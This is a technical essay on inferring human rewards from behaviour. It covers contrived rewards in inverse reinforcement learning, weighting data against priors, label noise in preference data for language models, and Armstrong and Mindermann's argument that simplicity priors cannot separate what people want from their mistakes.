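Most people would say, probably correctly, that nobody wants to drive slowly on ten arbitrary dates. They base this on their experience of what people want, which the learner can use only if someone puts that knowledge into the prior.

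### When the exceptions follow a rule

Suppose the learner also has weather records and finds that the ten slow mornings were exactly the ten rainy ones. "She takes the slow road when it rains" is much shorter than a list of dates. If the learner has about a thousand yes-or-no facts about each morning, picking out rain takes about 10 bits. That is 40 bits fewer than the noise explanation needs, so the learner favors the rule over noise by about a trillion to 1.

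This rules out random slips but doesn't explain why she changes roads. She may enjoy the slow road in the rain or feel safer on it, in which case the rule belongs in her reward function. Or she may want to arrive early and wrongly believe that the fast road floods, in which case the rule belongs in her planner. It takes about the same number of bits in either place and predicts the same choices.

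She made no mistakes in 100 mornings if it is a taste, but ten if it is a false belief, in which case a car that detects that the road is dry should take the fast route. Most of the interesting human errors can be read in both ways, because they tend to have causes and therefore follow patterns. As the learner gets better at finding these patterns, it can attribute fewer errors to noise and must choose more often between a strange preference and a faulty planner. At the extremes, either the reward or the planner alone can explain all the behavior.

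### What a stronger agent would do with the reward

A contrived reward does no harm if it is used only to predict people. But the purpose of inferring a reward is to have a more capable agent maximise it, and Christiano didn't expect satisfactory results if the agent were given a contrived one.

Where the learner has data, the agent copies the person. Christiano's reward causes this directly, because the agent earns 1 for each predicted action. The log-policy reward has a similar effect. If each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, the total reward for a route is the sum of the logarithms of its steps' probabilities, divided by β. Before that division, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole route, so the agent takes the route that the person would be most likely to take. Making the agent more intelligent helps it find that route but doesn't improve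 its ability to get her to work.

In one of Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, a demonstrator on a 10 × 10 grid moves right for a few steps and stops. They then reverse the controls, so that "right" moves the agent left, and have the agent plan with the average reward. The agent tries to replay the demonstrator's actions. This is correct if the demonstrator liked pressing "right", but if she was trying to reach a square on the right, the agent should have pressed "left".

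Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour places almost no limit on the reward in situations she never visits, except that the reward must not make it worthwhile for her to go there. The behaviour of an agent that learns from her depends, in those situations, mostly on the assumptions built into the learning algorithm. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates how to bake a cake. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in her kitchen may lead to different behaviour in a kitchen with options hers lacked.

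A learner can misjudge even a familiar choice if the odds of its outcomes change. Suppose a woman regularly takes a bus that goes to the beach half the time and to the museum half the time. From her choices, the learner can infer that she values the ride at, say, 5 on average, but it can't tell whether the beach and the museum are worth 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or −90 and 100 to her. If the bus company then sends every bus to the beach, the learner's estimate of the ride's value could be anything.

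Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's consequences change, then for any value one picks, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value after the change. The theorem requires the reward to depend on where an action leads. If it depends only on the situation and the action, riding the bus is still worth 5 after the change, whether or not she likes the beach.

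In practice, IRL methods usually learn more useful rewards than these contrived ones. *BC-IRL* (2023) tests whether learned rewards can train new agents to reach goals that were not in the demonstrations. With AIRL, an existing method, performance falls as the new goals overlap less with the old ones. But for all the IRL methods compared, training a new agent on the learned reward typically works better than reusing the learned policy. A reward that only favored copying the demonstrations would be unlikely to produce that result. However, the experiments measure how well rewards carry over to new locations, and don't test whether a reward leaves out a demonstrator's systematic errors.

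### Cannell's priors and Christiano's answer

Cannell had already suggested a remedy in the comment to which Christiano was replying. His second version of the plan trains the world model first, on transitions alone, using data that include situations in which nobody acts. Because the learner fits the world model before it tries to explain what people do, it cannot build their behaviour into that model. Cannell also wanted to limit the world model's size. Neuroscientists know roughly how complex the circuits of the human cortex are, and a model of a person's planning should not need to be more complex than that. A planner with limited capacity would also make some of the errors that people make, so the learner would have less need to explain those errors through the reward.

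He first conceded that this did not fully answer the objection, but said it would at least make the inferred reward more sensible. After Christiano described the contrived reward, Cannell wrote that it was not a problem for the second version.

That seems too optimistic. Training the world model separately does prevent the failure Cannell himself had noticed, in which the reward is 1 everywhere and the world model alone accounts for the person's behavior. But Christiano's reward doesn't alter the world model. It needs a prediction of what the person will do, and nothing in the second version stops the reward function from containing one. If the training data show other people, the world model may already include a predictor of human actions that the reward can use. Limiting the planner's size helps only to the extent that the limited planner makes the same errors as the person. Each error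 it fails to reproduce still lowers the probability assigned to the person's actual choices, and a contrived reward would avoid that loss.

Cannell's proposed test case, learning to play Atari games from expert players, avoids the problem for a different reason. He expected the learner to recover the score easily because the score is a simple function of what is on the screen. If the reward can depend only on the screen, it can't depend on whether an action matches a prediction about the player. Christiano agreed that IRL could probably outperform imitation there. For a person's life as a whole, nobody has a comparably short list of what the reward may depend on.

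Cannell expected later versions to need increasingly complex models of human-like brains as priors, along with more complicated training. Christiano replied that this was exactly his concern, that "things get pretty hairy". He also doubted that the resulting systems would compete with the best agents developers could build more directly, in which case developers would have a reason to leave out the careful priors. Cannell still thought the approach was right, but he came to think that IRL, "if taken all the way", seemed to require reverse engineering the brain.

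## How much weight the data get against the prior

In the 2015 discussion, Cannell argued that the prior would hardly matter. The training data in Christiano's problem are perfect and nearly infinite, so he expected them to overwhelm the few bits of structure he wanted to build in. Christiano agreed that the data would overwhelm the prior but thought this was the problem, because the part of the model labelled "utility function" would then contain whatever improved the learner's predictions.

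He suggested that a learner could instead "assign low total weight" to the training data and rely on a prior that favours simple rewards. It could then infer that some decisions were probably mistakes, because only an artificial reward would explain them. He called this "very delicate", and thought it required more attention to the prior than was possible if the learner also had to predict people well.

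### The price of an exception

A learner can discount its data by raising the likelihood to a power α, the data weight:

P(R | data, α) ∝ P(R) × P(data | R)^α

When α is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and when α is 0, the learner keeps its prior whatever it observes. When α is 1/2, the learner needs two mornings to learn what it would learn from one under Bayes' rule.

Now suppose the prior favours short descriptions, so that every extra bit in the reward halves its probability. Adding a clause of c bits divides the prior by 2^c. If the clause makes the data s bits shorter to encode, it multiplies the likelihood by 2^s, and the weighted likelihood by 2^(αs). The learner therefore adopts the clause when

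c < α × s.

The commuter took the slow road on ten of 100 mornings, and the learner assumes she takes the road she prefers nine times in ten. If she wants speed, each slow morning has a probability of 0.1. Adding "except on 14 March" to her reward makes the slow road the right choice on that date and raises its probability to 0.9. Her choices then take log₂(0.9/0.1) = log₂ 9, or 3.17, fewer bits to encode. Naming one date out of 100 takes 6.64 bits, so the learner adds the clause only if α, the weight on the data, is above 6.64/3.17, or 2.1.

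If the ten slow mornings were the ten rainy ones, a 10-bit clause about rain covers them all and saves 31.7 bits. The learner adopts the clause if α is above 0.32. Under ordinary Bayes, where α is 1, the learner therefore accepts the clause about rain but rejects the one about a single date.

When α is below 0.32, the learner treats all ten rainy mornings as mistakes, even if the commuter loves the slow road in the rain. As α falls, the learner sooner stops recognizing preferences that she has fewer chances to act on. The learner needs four exceptions to justify a 10-bit clause when α is 1, seven when it is 1/2 and 32 when it is 0.1. A weight low enough to remove every contrived clause can also remove many real preferences.

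AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gave an example in which a learner could miss a real preference even without discounting the data. A pilot wants to dock at a space station and dislikes hard braking, so she slows down by braking twice at strength 1 instead of once at strength 2. The rocket's engine is noisy, and 5 per cent of the time it delivers one unit less than she asked for. The learner could therefore conclude either that she was avoiding hard braking or that she asked for it and the engine delivered less.

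The noise explanation uses one fewer reward feature. If the prior favours the shorter reward by more than about 20 to 1, the learner concludes that the pilot does not mind hard braking. It infers that she wants to avoid hard braking only if describing that wish takes fewer than about 4.3 bits, or about 2.2 bits when α is 1/2.

Armstrong worried that a learner would underestimate how complex human desires are. He suggested not penalising complexity until the reward reaches some reasonable size. He also noted that more flights quickly separate a wish from noise, since the engine is unlikely to fall short every time. Giving the data less weight slows this down.

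### The assumed error rate is also a weight

The assumed error rate also changes how much influence the data have, even if α stays fixed. If the learner assumes that the commuter errs only one morning in a thousand, explaining a slow morning saves log₂(0.999/0.001), or 9.96 bits, which is more than the 6.64 bits needed to add a date to her reward. With α at 1, the learner therefore adds all ten dates. Lowering α to 0.32 would give the data the same weight as assuming one error in ten with α at 1.

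When every candidate reward favours one of two roads and the error rate is fixed, lowering the data's weight, α, is exactly equivalent to raising the assumed error rate. Halving α turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, as does raising the error rate from one in ten to one in four. In the Boltzmann model, lowering α is only approximately equivalent to lowering β, because α multiplies β in the numerator but changes the denominator differently. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, make the same observation about regression, where the weight can stand in for the inverse of the noise variance in one part of the formula but not in the other.

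For a learner that averages over all error rates instead of assuming one, noise and a list of dates tie at 50.6 bits. In this case, discounting the data slightly, with α at 0.9, gives the result Christiano wanted. The list's total comes entirely from the prior, so it stays at 50.6 bits. The total for noise falls to 45.9 bits, so noise is favored by about 27 to 1. After 1,000 mornings with 100 slow ones, noise is ahead by 47 bits.

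### Why the total weight matters

A list of dates has to grow with the record, but a short rule covers most habits for as long as they last.

Two commuters both want to save time. One takes the slow road every Friday out of habit and gains nothing from it. The other takes it whenever it rains, which is one morning in ten, because she enjoys it. The rule describing each pattern takes 10 bits. The learner should leave the Friday rule out of the first commuter's reward function and include the rain rule in the second's.

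With any fixed α, the learner eventually adopts the Friday rule. Even at α = 0.01, after about 1,600 mornings the weighted saving in bits from explaining the habit is enough to offset the bits needed to state the rule. That is why Christiano's word "total" matters. Keeping the total weight constant means setting α = C/n for a record of n mornings, so that a record of any length counts as only C mornings.

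With such a cap, the Friday rule enters the reward if C is above about 16, and the rain rule if C is above about 32. A learner with C at 20 would wrongly count the habit as a wish and the pleasure as a slip. No value of C gets both women right, because a uniform discount removes whatever is rare or complicated to describe, and mistakes can be common and simple.

### How statisticians set the weight

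Statisticians use the same weighted posterior when they know that their model is wrong, and they have several ways of choosing α.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start from a loss, which is any score for how badly a hypothesis fits the data. They look for the beliefs that minimise the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The solution is

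new belief ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss).

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, this is the weighted posterior with w as α. For other losses, the scale is arbitrary and the analyst has to choose w. Bissiri and colleagues offer several methods without recommending one. An analyst can match the losses expected from the prior and from one observation, put a prior on w itself, or count how many observations the prior is equivalent to.

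They also show that an analyst can set α by stating how far one imagined data set should shift the odds between two hypotheses. For example, if the error model implies that a single slow morning should shift the odds between "scenery" and "time" by 9 to 1, but the analyst thinks the shift should be 3 to 1, then α is 1/2. The choice still depends on the analyst's judgement, which this method makes explicit.

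Grünwald and van Ommen wanted to learn the weight from the data. In their main example, the true relationship is a flat line. About half the data points lie exactly on it and the rest scatter around it, but the model assumes the same amount of scatter everywhere. Given 100 points and a choice of polynomials up to degree 50, ordinary Bayes fits a curve that follows the scatter. The curve resembles a contrived reward, since both use extra complexity to explain noise.

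The SafeBayes algorithm tries a series of weights from 1 downwards. For each weight, it goes through the data in order. Before each new point, it computes the weighted posterior from the earlier points, then the expected loss from predicting the new point with one hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It keeps the weight with the smallest total loss. It scores single hypotheses because an average over many bad hypotheses can predict well even when none of them does. In the flat-line example, SafeBayes chose a weight of about 0.4 and predicted well. Choosing the weight by the usual Bayesian method tended to give values near 1 and didn't help.

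Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, come closest to Christiano's idea. They assume that ideal data exist which follow the model, and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of them. Instead of asking how probable the exact record is, they ask how probable it is that ideal data would come close to it. If closeness means relative entropy (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) and the tolerance has an exponential prior with mean 1/c, the answer is approximately a weighted posterior with

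α = 1 / (1 + n/c).

For small n, α is near 1. As n grows, the total weight αn approaches c and never exceeds it.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this by testing whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. They want to tolerate corruption that moves the success rate by about 0.02, which corresponds to a relative entropy of about 2 × 0.02² and a c of 1,250. When the recorded rate is 0.51, ordinary Bayesian inference eventually rejects the hypothesis that the rate is one half, while the coarsened posterior keeps favouring it. When the recorded rate is 0.56, both reject it given enough data.

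To use this on a commuter, the learner needs an estimate of how far people's habits move their choices away from the error model. If it expects habits to raise the share of slow mornings from 10 to 20 per cent, the relative entropy is 0.044 and c is about 23 mornings. That lies between 16 and 32, so the learner would misread both the Friday habit and the pleasure in the rain. Miller and Dunson designed the method for small corruptions of unknown form, but a regular habit is not small and has a definite pattern.

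Statisticians have also criticised coarsening. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, found it robust in many scenarios, but point out that it has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations. They add that analysts may have to run a slow computation dozens of times to find a suitable tolerance by rule of thumb. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared several ways of choosing the weight. They found that each method aims at a different target and that, in some examples, none could make up for how wrong the model was.

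### Why better predictions don't reveal the true reward

With a reasonable amount of data, trying several weights and keeping the one that best predicts new choices often can't work, even for improving predictions. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) simulated a simple problem 1,000 times with weights from 0.01 to 100, and predictive accuracy hardly differed over a wide range of weights. They prove that, under general conditions, the weight stops mattering as the sample grows, because the posterior settles on the same hypothesis whatever the weight. The weight can still matter in small samples, and the proof does not cover coarsened posteriors, which never settle on one hypothesis.

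When α, the weight on the data, is chosen by predictive accuracy, the posterior settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth. Analysts often want this in regression, and Grünwald and van Ommen show that in their linear models the same hypothesis also gives the smallest squared errors. But inverse learning aims to recover the true reward. If a woman takes the slow road on Fridays out of habit, the reward that best predicts her choices is one that favours the slow road on Fridays, unless the learner's error model already includes such habits. Choosing α by predictive accuracy therefore favours that reward over the true one.

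Some pairs of explanations predict the same choices, so the learner's odds between them equal the prior odds, whatever the weight α. For example, a driver might take the slow road in the rain because they prefer it or because they falsely believe that the fast road floods.

### Weights on single choices

A uniform discount reduces the influence of the commuter's good decisions as much as that of her mistakes. It seems better to discount only the mistakes, by giving each choice i its own weight wᵢ:

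P(R) × the product, over all choices i, of P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)^wᵢ.

A natural candidate for wᵢ is the probability that choice i was correct, but this depends on what the learner already believes about the reward. For the commuter with three fast mornings and one slow one, equal priors on "time" and "scenery" give the slow morning a weight of only 0.012. A prior of 99 to 1 in favour of "scenery" makes the learner discount the fast mornings more.

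The error model matters just as much. If the learner has equal priors but assumes she takes the better road only six times in ten, the weight of the slow morning rises from 0.012 to 0.31.

Using these weights to infer the reward again makes the two learners more confident in opposite conclusions, although both have the same data from four mornings. With even priors, the probability of "time" rises from 0.988 to 0.998. With the prior that favours "scenery", it falls from 0.45 to 0.06, and recomputing the weights once more brings it down to 0.002. The added confidence is unjustified because the error model had already allowed for mistakes, and the weights allow for them again.

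Weights can also come from outside this loop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collects one batch of demonstrations without guidance and another after directing people's attention to features they had neglected. It gives each batch its own reliability in the Boltzmann model and tunes both values on simulated human feedback. The weights then reflect how the researchers collected the data, but their quality depends on how well the simulated humans match real ones.

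### Errors in preference data for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice on a large scale. People compare two answers and say which is better, and the developers train the model to produce answers people prefer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, assumes that the probability of each judgement follows the Boltzmann model with two options.

Estimates of how many judgements are wrong vary widely. *PORT* (2026) cites a range of 20 to 40 per cent for commonly used datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 3.6 per cent for HelpSteer, 39 per cent for HH-RLHF and 48 per cent for SHP, all datasets labelled by humans. If errors were random, labels that are wrong 48 per cent of the time would be little better than coin tosses. Any such figure also depends on some standard for the right answer,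 which the comparisons were supposed to provide.

One way to allow for mistaken choices is to assume a single error rate for the whole dataset, which discounts every comparison equally. Another is to filter out suspicious comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes excluding people who answer inconsistently and questions where the wording changes the answer. It warns that this may also discard valid judgements, and suggests giving suspicious comparisons less weight instead.

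Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own reliability w. If the fitted preferences assign probability p to the recorded judgement, the method replaces p with

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.1, so the judgement looks wrong. If w is 1, the method uses the label as given and the probability stays at 0.1. If w is 1/2, the probability is 0.5 whatever the preferences are, so the comparison has no influence. If w is 0, the method reverses the label and the probability becomes 0.9.

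If the weights could change without penalty, any set of preferences could fit any data, because the method could reverse every judgement that conflicted with them. Luo and colleagues therefore penalise moving a weight away from 1. This penalty works like the 6.64 bits for naming a date, but it applies to calling a choice a mistake rather than to adding an exception to the reward. The larger the penalty, the worse a judgement must fit the inferred preferences before the method reverses it.

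A single judgement also provides limited information. Luo and colleagues prove that even a method given the true preferences, and assigned a 50% prior probability of a reversal, would misclassify a comparison with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the difference in value between the two answers. If people choose the better answer nine times in ten, the method would misclassify one comparison in ten.

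In one experiment, a language model was fine-tuned on data in which 10 to 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. Its win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it was higher than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The method is built to correct a minority of reversed labels, as it did here.

The formula gives the same probabilities if one reverses all the preferences and replaces every w with 1 − w, so people who want one thing and report it correctly look the same as people who want the opposite and always report it wrongly. Luo and colleagues deal with this by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which trusts the labels. Their proof that the method recovers the true preferences requires this first fit to point in the right direction. If most people prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the first fit will point the wrong way, and the method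 may then treat the few choices of the correct answer as mistakes.

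## Why a preference for simple explanations does not settle the matter

Giving the data less weight cannot help a learner choose between explanations that predict the same choices. Only its prior can, and the usual general-purpose prior is Occam's razor, which favours shorter explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this prior cannot distinguish a sensible account of what a person wants from its exact opposite. They also think it favours some accounts that nobody would accept.

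### Planner-reward pairs

The learner in their argument is given the environment and, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the person's complete policy π. For simplicity, the policy is deterministic, with one action for each situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Here, the planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the human's policy π if p(R) = π. Many pairs are compatible, and the learner has to find a good one.

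Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward function. A person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p),

and a learner with no prior P(p) over planners cannot calculate it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

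They also bound how badly an agent could do if it acted for her without knowing her true reward function. Regret is the most value an agent could have achieved under the true reward function minus the value it does achieve. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward.

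The bound holds because every reward function R has a negative, −R. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, which are worth 10 and 0. An agent whose policy is worth 7 has a regret of 3. Under −R the best policy is worth 0 and the agent's is worth −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so one of them is always at least 5. This is a worst case, and a learner can expect to do much better if something gives it good reason to think −R improbable.

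### Five accounts of one commuter

Suppose a commuter wants to save time. She takes the fast road on dry mornings and the slow road in the rain, because she wrongly believes the fast road floods. In a sensible pair (p, R), R contains the wish to save time and p contains the false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate pairs that fit her policy just as well.

One pair combines the indifferent planner p_π, which returns π for every reward function, with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another combines the greedy planner p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with Christiano's contrived reward function R_π, which is 1 for whatever action she takes and 0 for any other.

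For the last one, define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The anti-greedy planner −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it fits her policy when paired with −R_π:

−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

The same two minus signs turn the sensible pair (p, R) into a reversed pair (−p, −R), which is also compatible.

| Pair | What she wants | Which drives are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
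| (p, R) | to save time | those on rainy mornings |
| (p_π, 0) | nothing | none |
| (p_g, R_π) | to do whatever she does | none |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | to avoid whatever she does | all |
| (−p, −R) | to lose time | those on dry mornings |

All five predict exactly the same drives, so the choice between them falls to the prior.

Opposite rewards can both plausibly explain the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house of kings and tens. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. In this round, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

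### How short the degenerate pairs are

The measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity. For a fixed programming language, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x.

No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Given p and R, a short program can apply one to the other and output π, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a,

where a is the length of the instruction "apply p to R". The degenerate pairs, in turn, are hardly longer than the policy. Given π, a few lines of code define the planner that always returns it, or the reward that pays 1 for following it. The zero reward and the greedy planner are also only a few lines each. So for each degenerate pair,

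K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b.

Together these give K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so the degenerate pairs are within a constant of the minimum. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is also within a constant of (p, R), because each is the other with two minus signs added.

A constant number of extra bits can still change a posterior greatly. If each bit halves the prior and the overhead is 20 bits, a degenerate pair could be a million times less probable than a sensible pair with no overhead. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because code that counts minutes lost is no longer than code that counts minutes saved, and a search for the lowest total takes no more bits than a search for the highest. The learner therefore has little or no reason based on simplicity to think that the commuter wants to arrive early rather than late.

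The razor favors a degenerate pair over the sensible one only if the sensible pair is longer than the policy by more than these constants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but state this only as a conjecture, because formally defining "sensible" would come close to solving the problem. They call pairs "reasonable" if they agree with human judgements about rationality.

A reasonable pair of reward function and planner has to specify more than the policy it explains. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an error known as anchoring. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains the prices people would pay, but a reasonable pair also has to specify how much of each person's price for each product is due to anchoring.

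People disagree about how to divide behaviour into preferences and mistakes. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If several divisions of the same policy look reasonable to different people, then specifying one of them takes information that the policy does not contain. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates this claim as an inequality, H(R, p) > H(π), meaning that the reward and planner together have more entropy than the policy.

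Finally, they point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They call this indicative, but not a proof.

The weakest part of the argument is the conjecture behind the claim that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. If the brain really does produce choices by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for a person's policy may do the same. That planner and reward would together be about as short as the policy, and the constants might then favour them over the degenerate pairs. Even so, they might not match what people mean by the person's wants. They would also be nearly tied with the reversed pair, a result that does not depend on the conjecture.

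### Changing the assumptions

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the true pair could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for that pair and every other pair takes millions of bits. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to languages in which the operations above (applying a planner, adding a minus sign, wrapping a policy into a reward) are all short. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since finding the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

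Complete knowledge of the policy helps the learner. A learner who knows only part of the policy still faces the same five accounts, because a pair that fits all of her behaviour also fits any part of it. The policy also need not be deterministic. The indifferent planner can return a random policy, and the Boltzmann model reproduces one if the reward is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities.

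A more promising change is to count running time as well as length. This penalizes the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every available action to find the one with the highest reward under R_π. Armstrong and Mindermann give two ways around this penalty. The indifferent planner avoids it by running the policy only once. And if planners may read the reward's source code, a slightly longer greedy planner can check whether that code just wraps a policy and, if so, run the policy directly.

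Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward does not help, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both as short as possible. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. A learner could meet this requirement by dividing all situations into two groups and using the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other.

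The proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah noted this when he introduced Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* in a series on learning human values, and he considered the proof only suggestive for other ways of penalising complexity in machine learning.

### Whether modest constraints are enough

Several readers of the post thought it proved less than its title claimed. One suggested requiring that the person's behaviour be much better than random at achieving R, and that the planner run quickly. This reader thought that even requiring only a simple reward and an effective planner should give more sensible results, though it would tend to pick out simple intermediate goals instead of final ones.

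These requirements do exclude the degenerate pairs. R_π takes as long to describe as the whole policy. Nobody can do better than random when the reward is always 0, and the commuter does very badly if her goal is to lose time.

Another reader gave the example of picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich rather than stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject the reversed rewards, under which he would have preferred the stabbing. He argued that a few such tests would remove large numbers of harmful rewards at once.

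Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But he believed that a great many rewards are simpler than the true one, so adding tests until only the true reward is left amounts to telling the learner what it is. He also suspected that the constraints would be harder to write down than they looked. The other reader then sketched a score for each pair, which combined how well the pair predicts what a person did and did not do, how much higher R is for the things done than for the things not done, and penalties for the complexity of each component. He admitted that it was unclear how to choose the examples of things not done, though he expected the obvious methods to work. The score favours rewards that are higher for what people do than for what they don't do, so it relies on the assumption that people mostly do what they want.

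Someone in the discussion asked what would happen if people's actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A learner that assumes people are better than random at getting what they want would have to infer that people wanted that future.

The critics' constraints easily remove the most absurd pairs but leave the commuter's case open. "She wants to save time" is a simple reward, and her choices satisfy it fairly well. "She wants to save time when it is dry and to take the slow road when it rains" is about ten bits longer, and her choices satisfy it perfectly. If a method favours both simplicity and effectiveness, its result depends on how many extra bits of reward a given improvement in effectiveness is worth. That trade-off determines whether her rainy drives count as mistakes, and it can't be inferred from her driving.

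Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that a learner cannot get from observation alone. People clearly have some, because they constantly judge one another's wants and errors and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions, combined with enough data, would determine the rest. Even the experiments that learn a planner from data tend to start with a normative assumption, for example that the planner is close to the Boltzmann model.

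Knowing in detail how a system works does not remove the need for these assumptions. Armstrong describes an agent H whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a third button, X, and then switch to a second button. X might be coercive brain surgery that overrides what H wants, a release from social obligations that had kept H from doing what it wanted, or a change in what H enjoys. A commenter on the original version of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* responded that his pen leaves marks on paper until he presses a button and the tip retracts, and asked what the pen's preferences were. He thought the framework did not apply to such things.

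### Scoring how goal-directed the behaviour is

Before crediting something with a reward, a learner could also check whether the reward explains its behaviour better than a plain description of what it does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device that maps inputs to outputs.

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which chooses each move from what is in front of it and its last move, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and errs at an unknown rate that the calculation averages over. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more probable by a factor of about 270 million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more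 probable by a factor of about 900. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 were enough.

On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted these moves far better when the researchers assumed that agents keep a single goal. Changing only that assumption, to let agents switch goals occasionally, made the agent description fit far better.

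These tests allowed only four goals, so a contrived reward could not be chosen. The general version allows any computable reward, and nearly every device can be described as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does. Orseau and colleagues noticed this problem for a prior that takes running time into account, and proposed doubling the penalty on a goal's length, from 2^(−length) to 2^(−2 × length). The 1,000-bit device is then preferred over a contrived 1,000-bit goal that copies it, while a 50-bit goal can still be preferred over the device.

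Doubling the penalty also makes the same goal most probable among agents as halving α would, so it too removes real but complicated wishes along with contrived ones.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts maximum-entropy IRL to score a system by how well modelling it as an optimiser predicts its decisions. If a mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, a reward for getting the cheese predicts its moves well. A reward for doing whatever the mouse does would predict them at least as well, so prediction alone doesn't rule it out. It is ruled out in this example because the reward can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese.

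Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a measure that does penalise contrived rewards directly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she scores a policy by its best result over all combinations of a reward and prior beliefs about the world. Leaving aside some technical details, the score for one combination is

(the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well) − (the length of the reward and the beliefs).

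If a reward for winning at chess takes 500 bits to write down, and the shortest program that can match a certain player takes 60,000, the score is the difference, 59,500. The contrived reward has to contain all of his moves. If these take 100,000 bits, the shortest program that does as well also takes about 100,000, and the score is close to 0. A reward of 0 everywhere also scores about 0, because any program does as well as he does. A reward for losing scores below 0, because a very short program can lose more reliably than he can. The degenerate pairs and the reversed pair therefore all score far below the reward for winning.

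The example assumes running time counts. Otherwise, a short program that searches every possible game to the end would match the player, and his score would be tiny. A commenter made a similar objection to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and Kosoy agreed that the version without computational limits is only a toy model and a realistic one has to account for computation.

A systematic mistake is a harder case for this measure. Suppose the player always loses his queen to a particular trap. Adding "except that he wants to fall for this trap" might lengthen the reward by 50 bits, and any program that matches him on the new reward also needs about 50 more bits. But the amended reward counts those losses as successes, so he scores better on it, and matching him takes a stronger program than the fairly weak one that was enough before. If that program takes 80,000 bits, the amended reward scores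 79,450, which beats the original reward's 59,500. The measure can therefore favour a reward that treats a systematic mistake as something the player wants, even though it rejects a reward that copies all of his behaviour.

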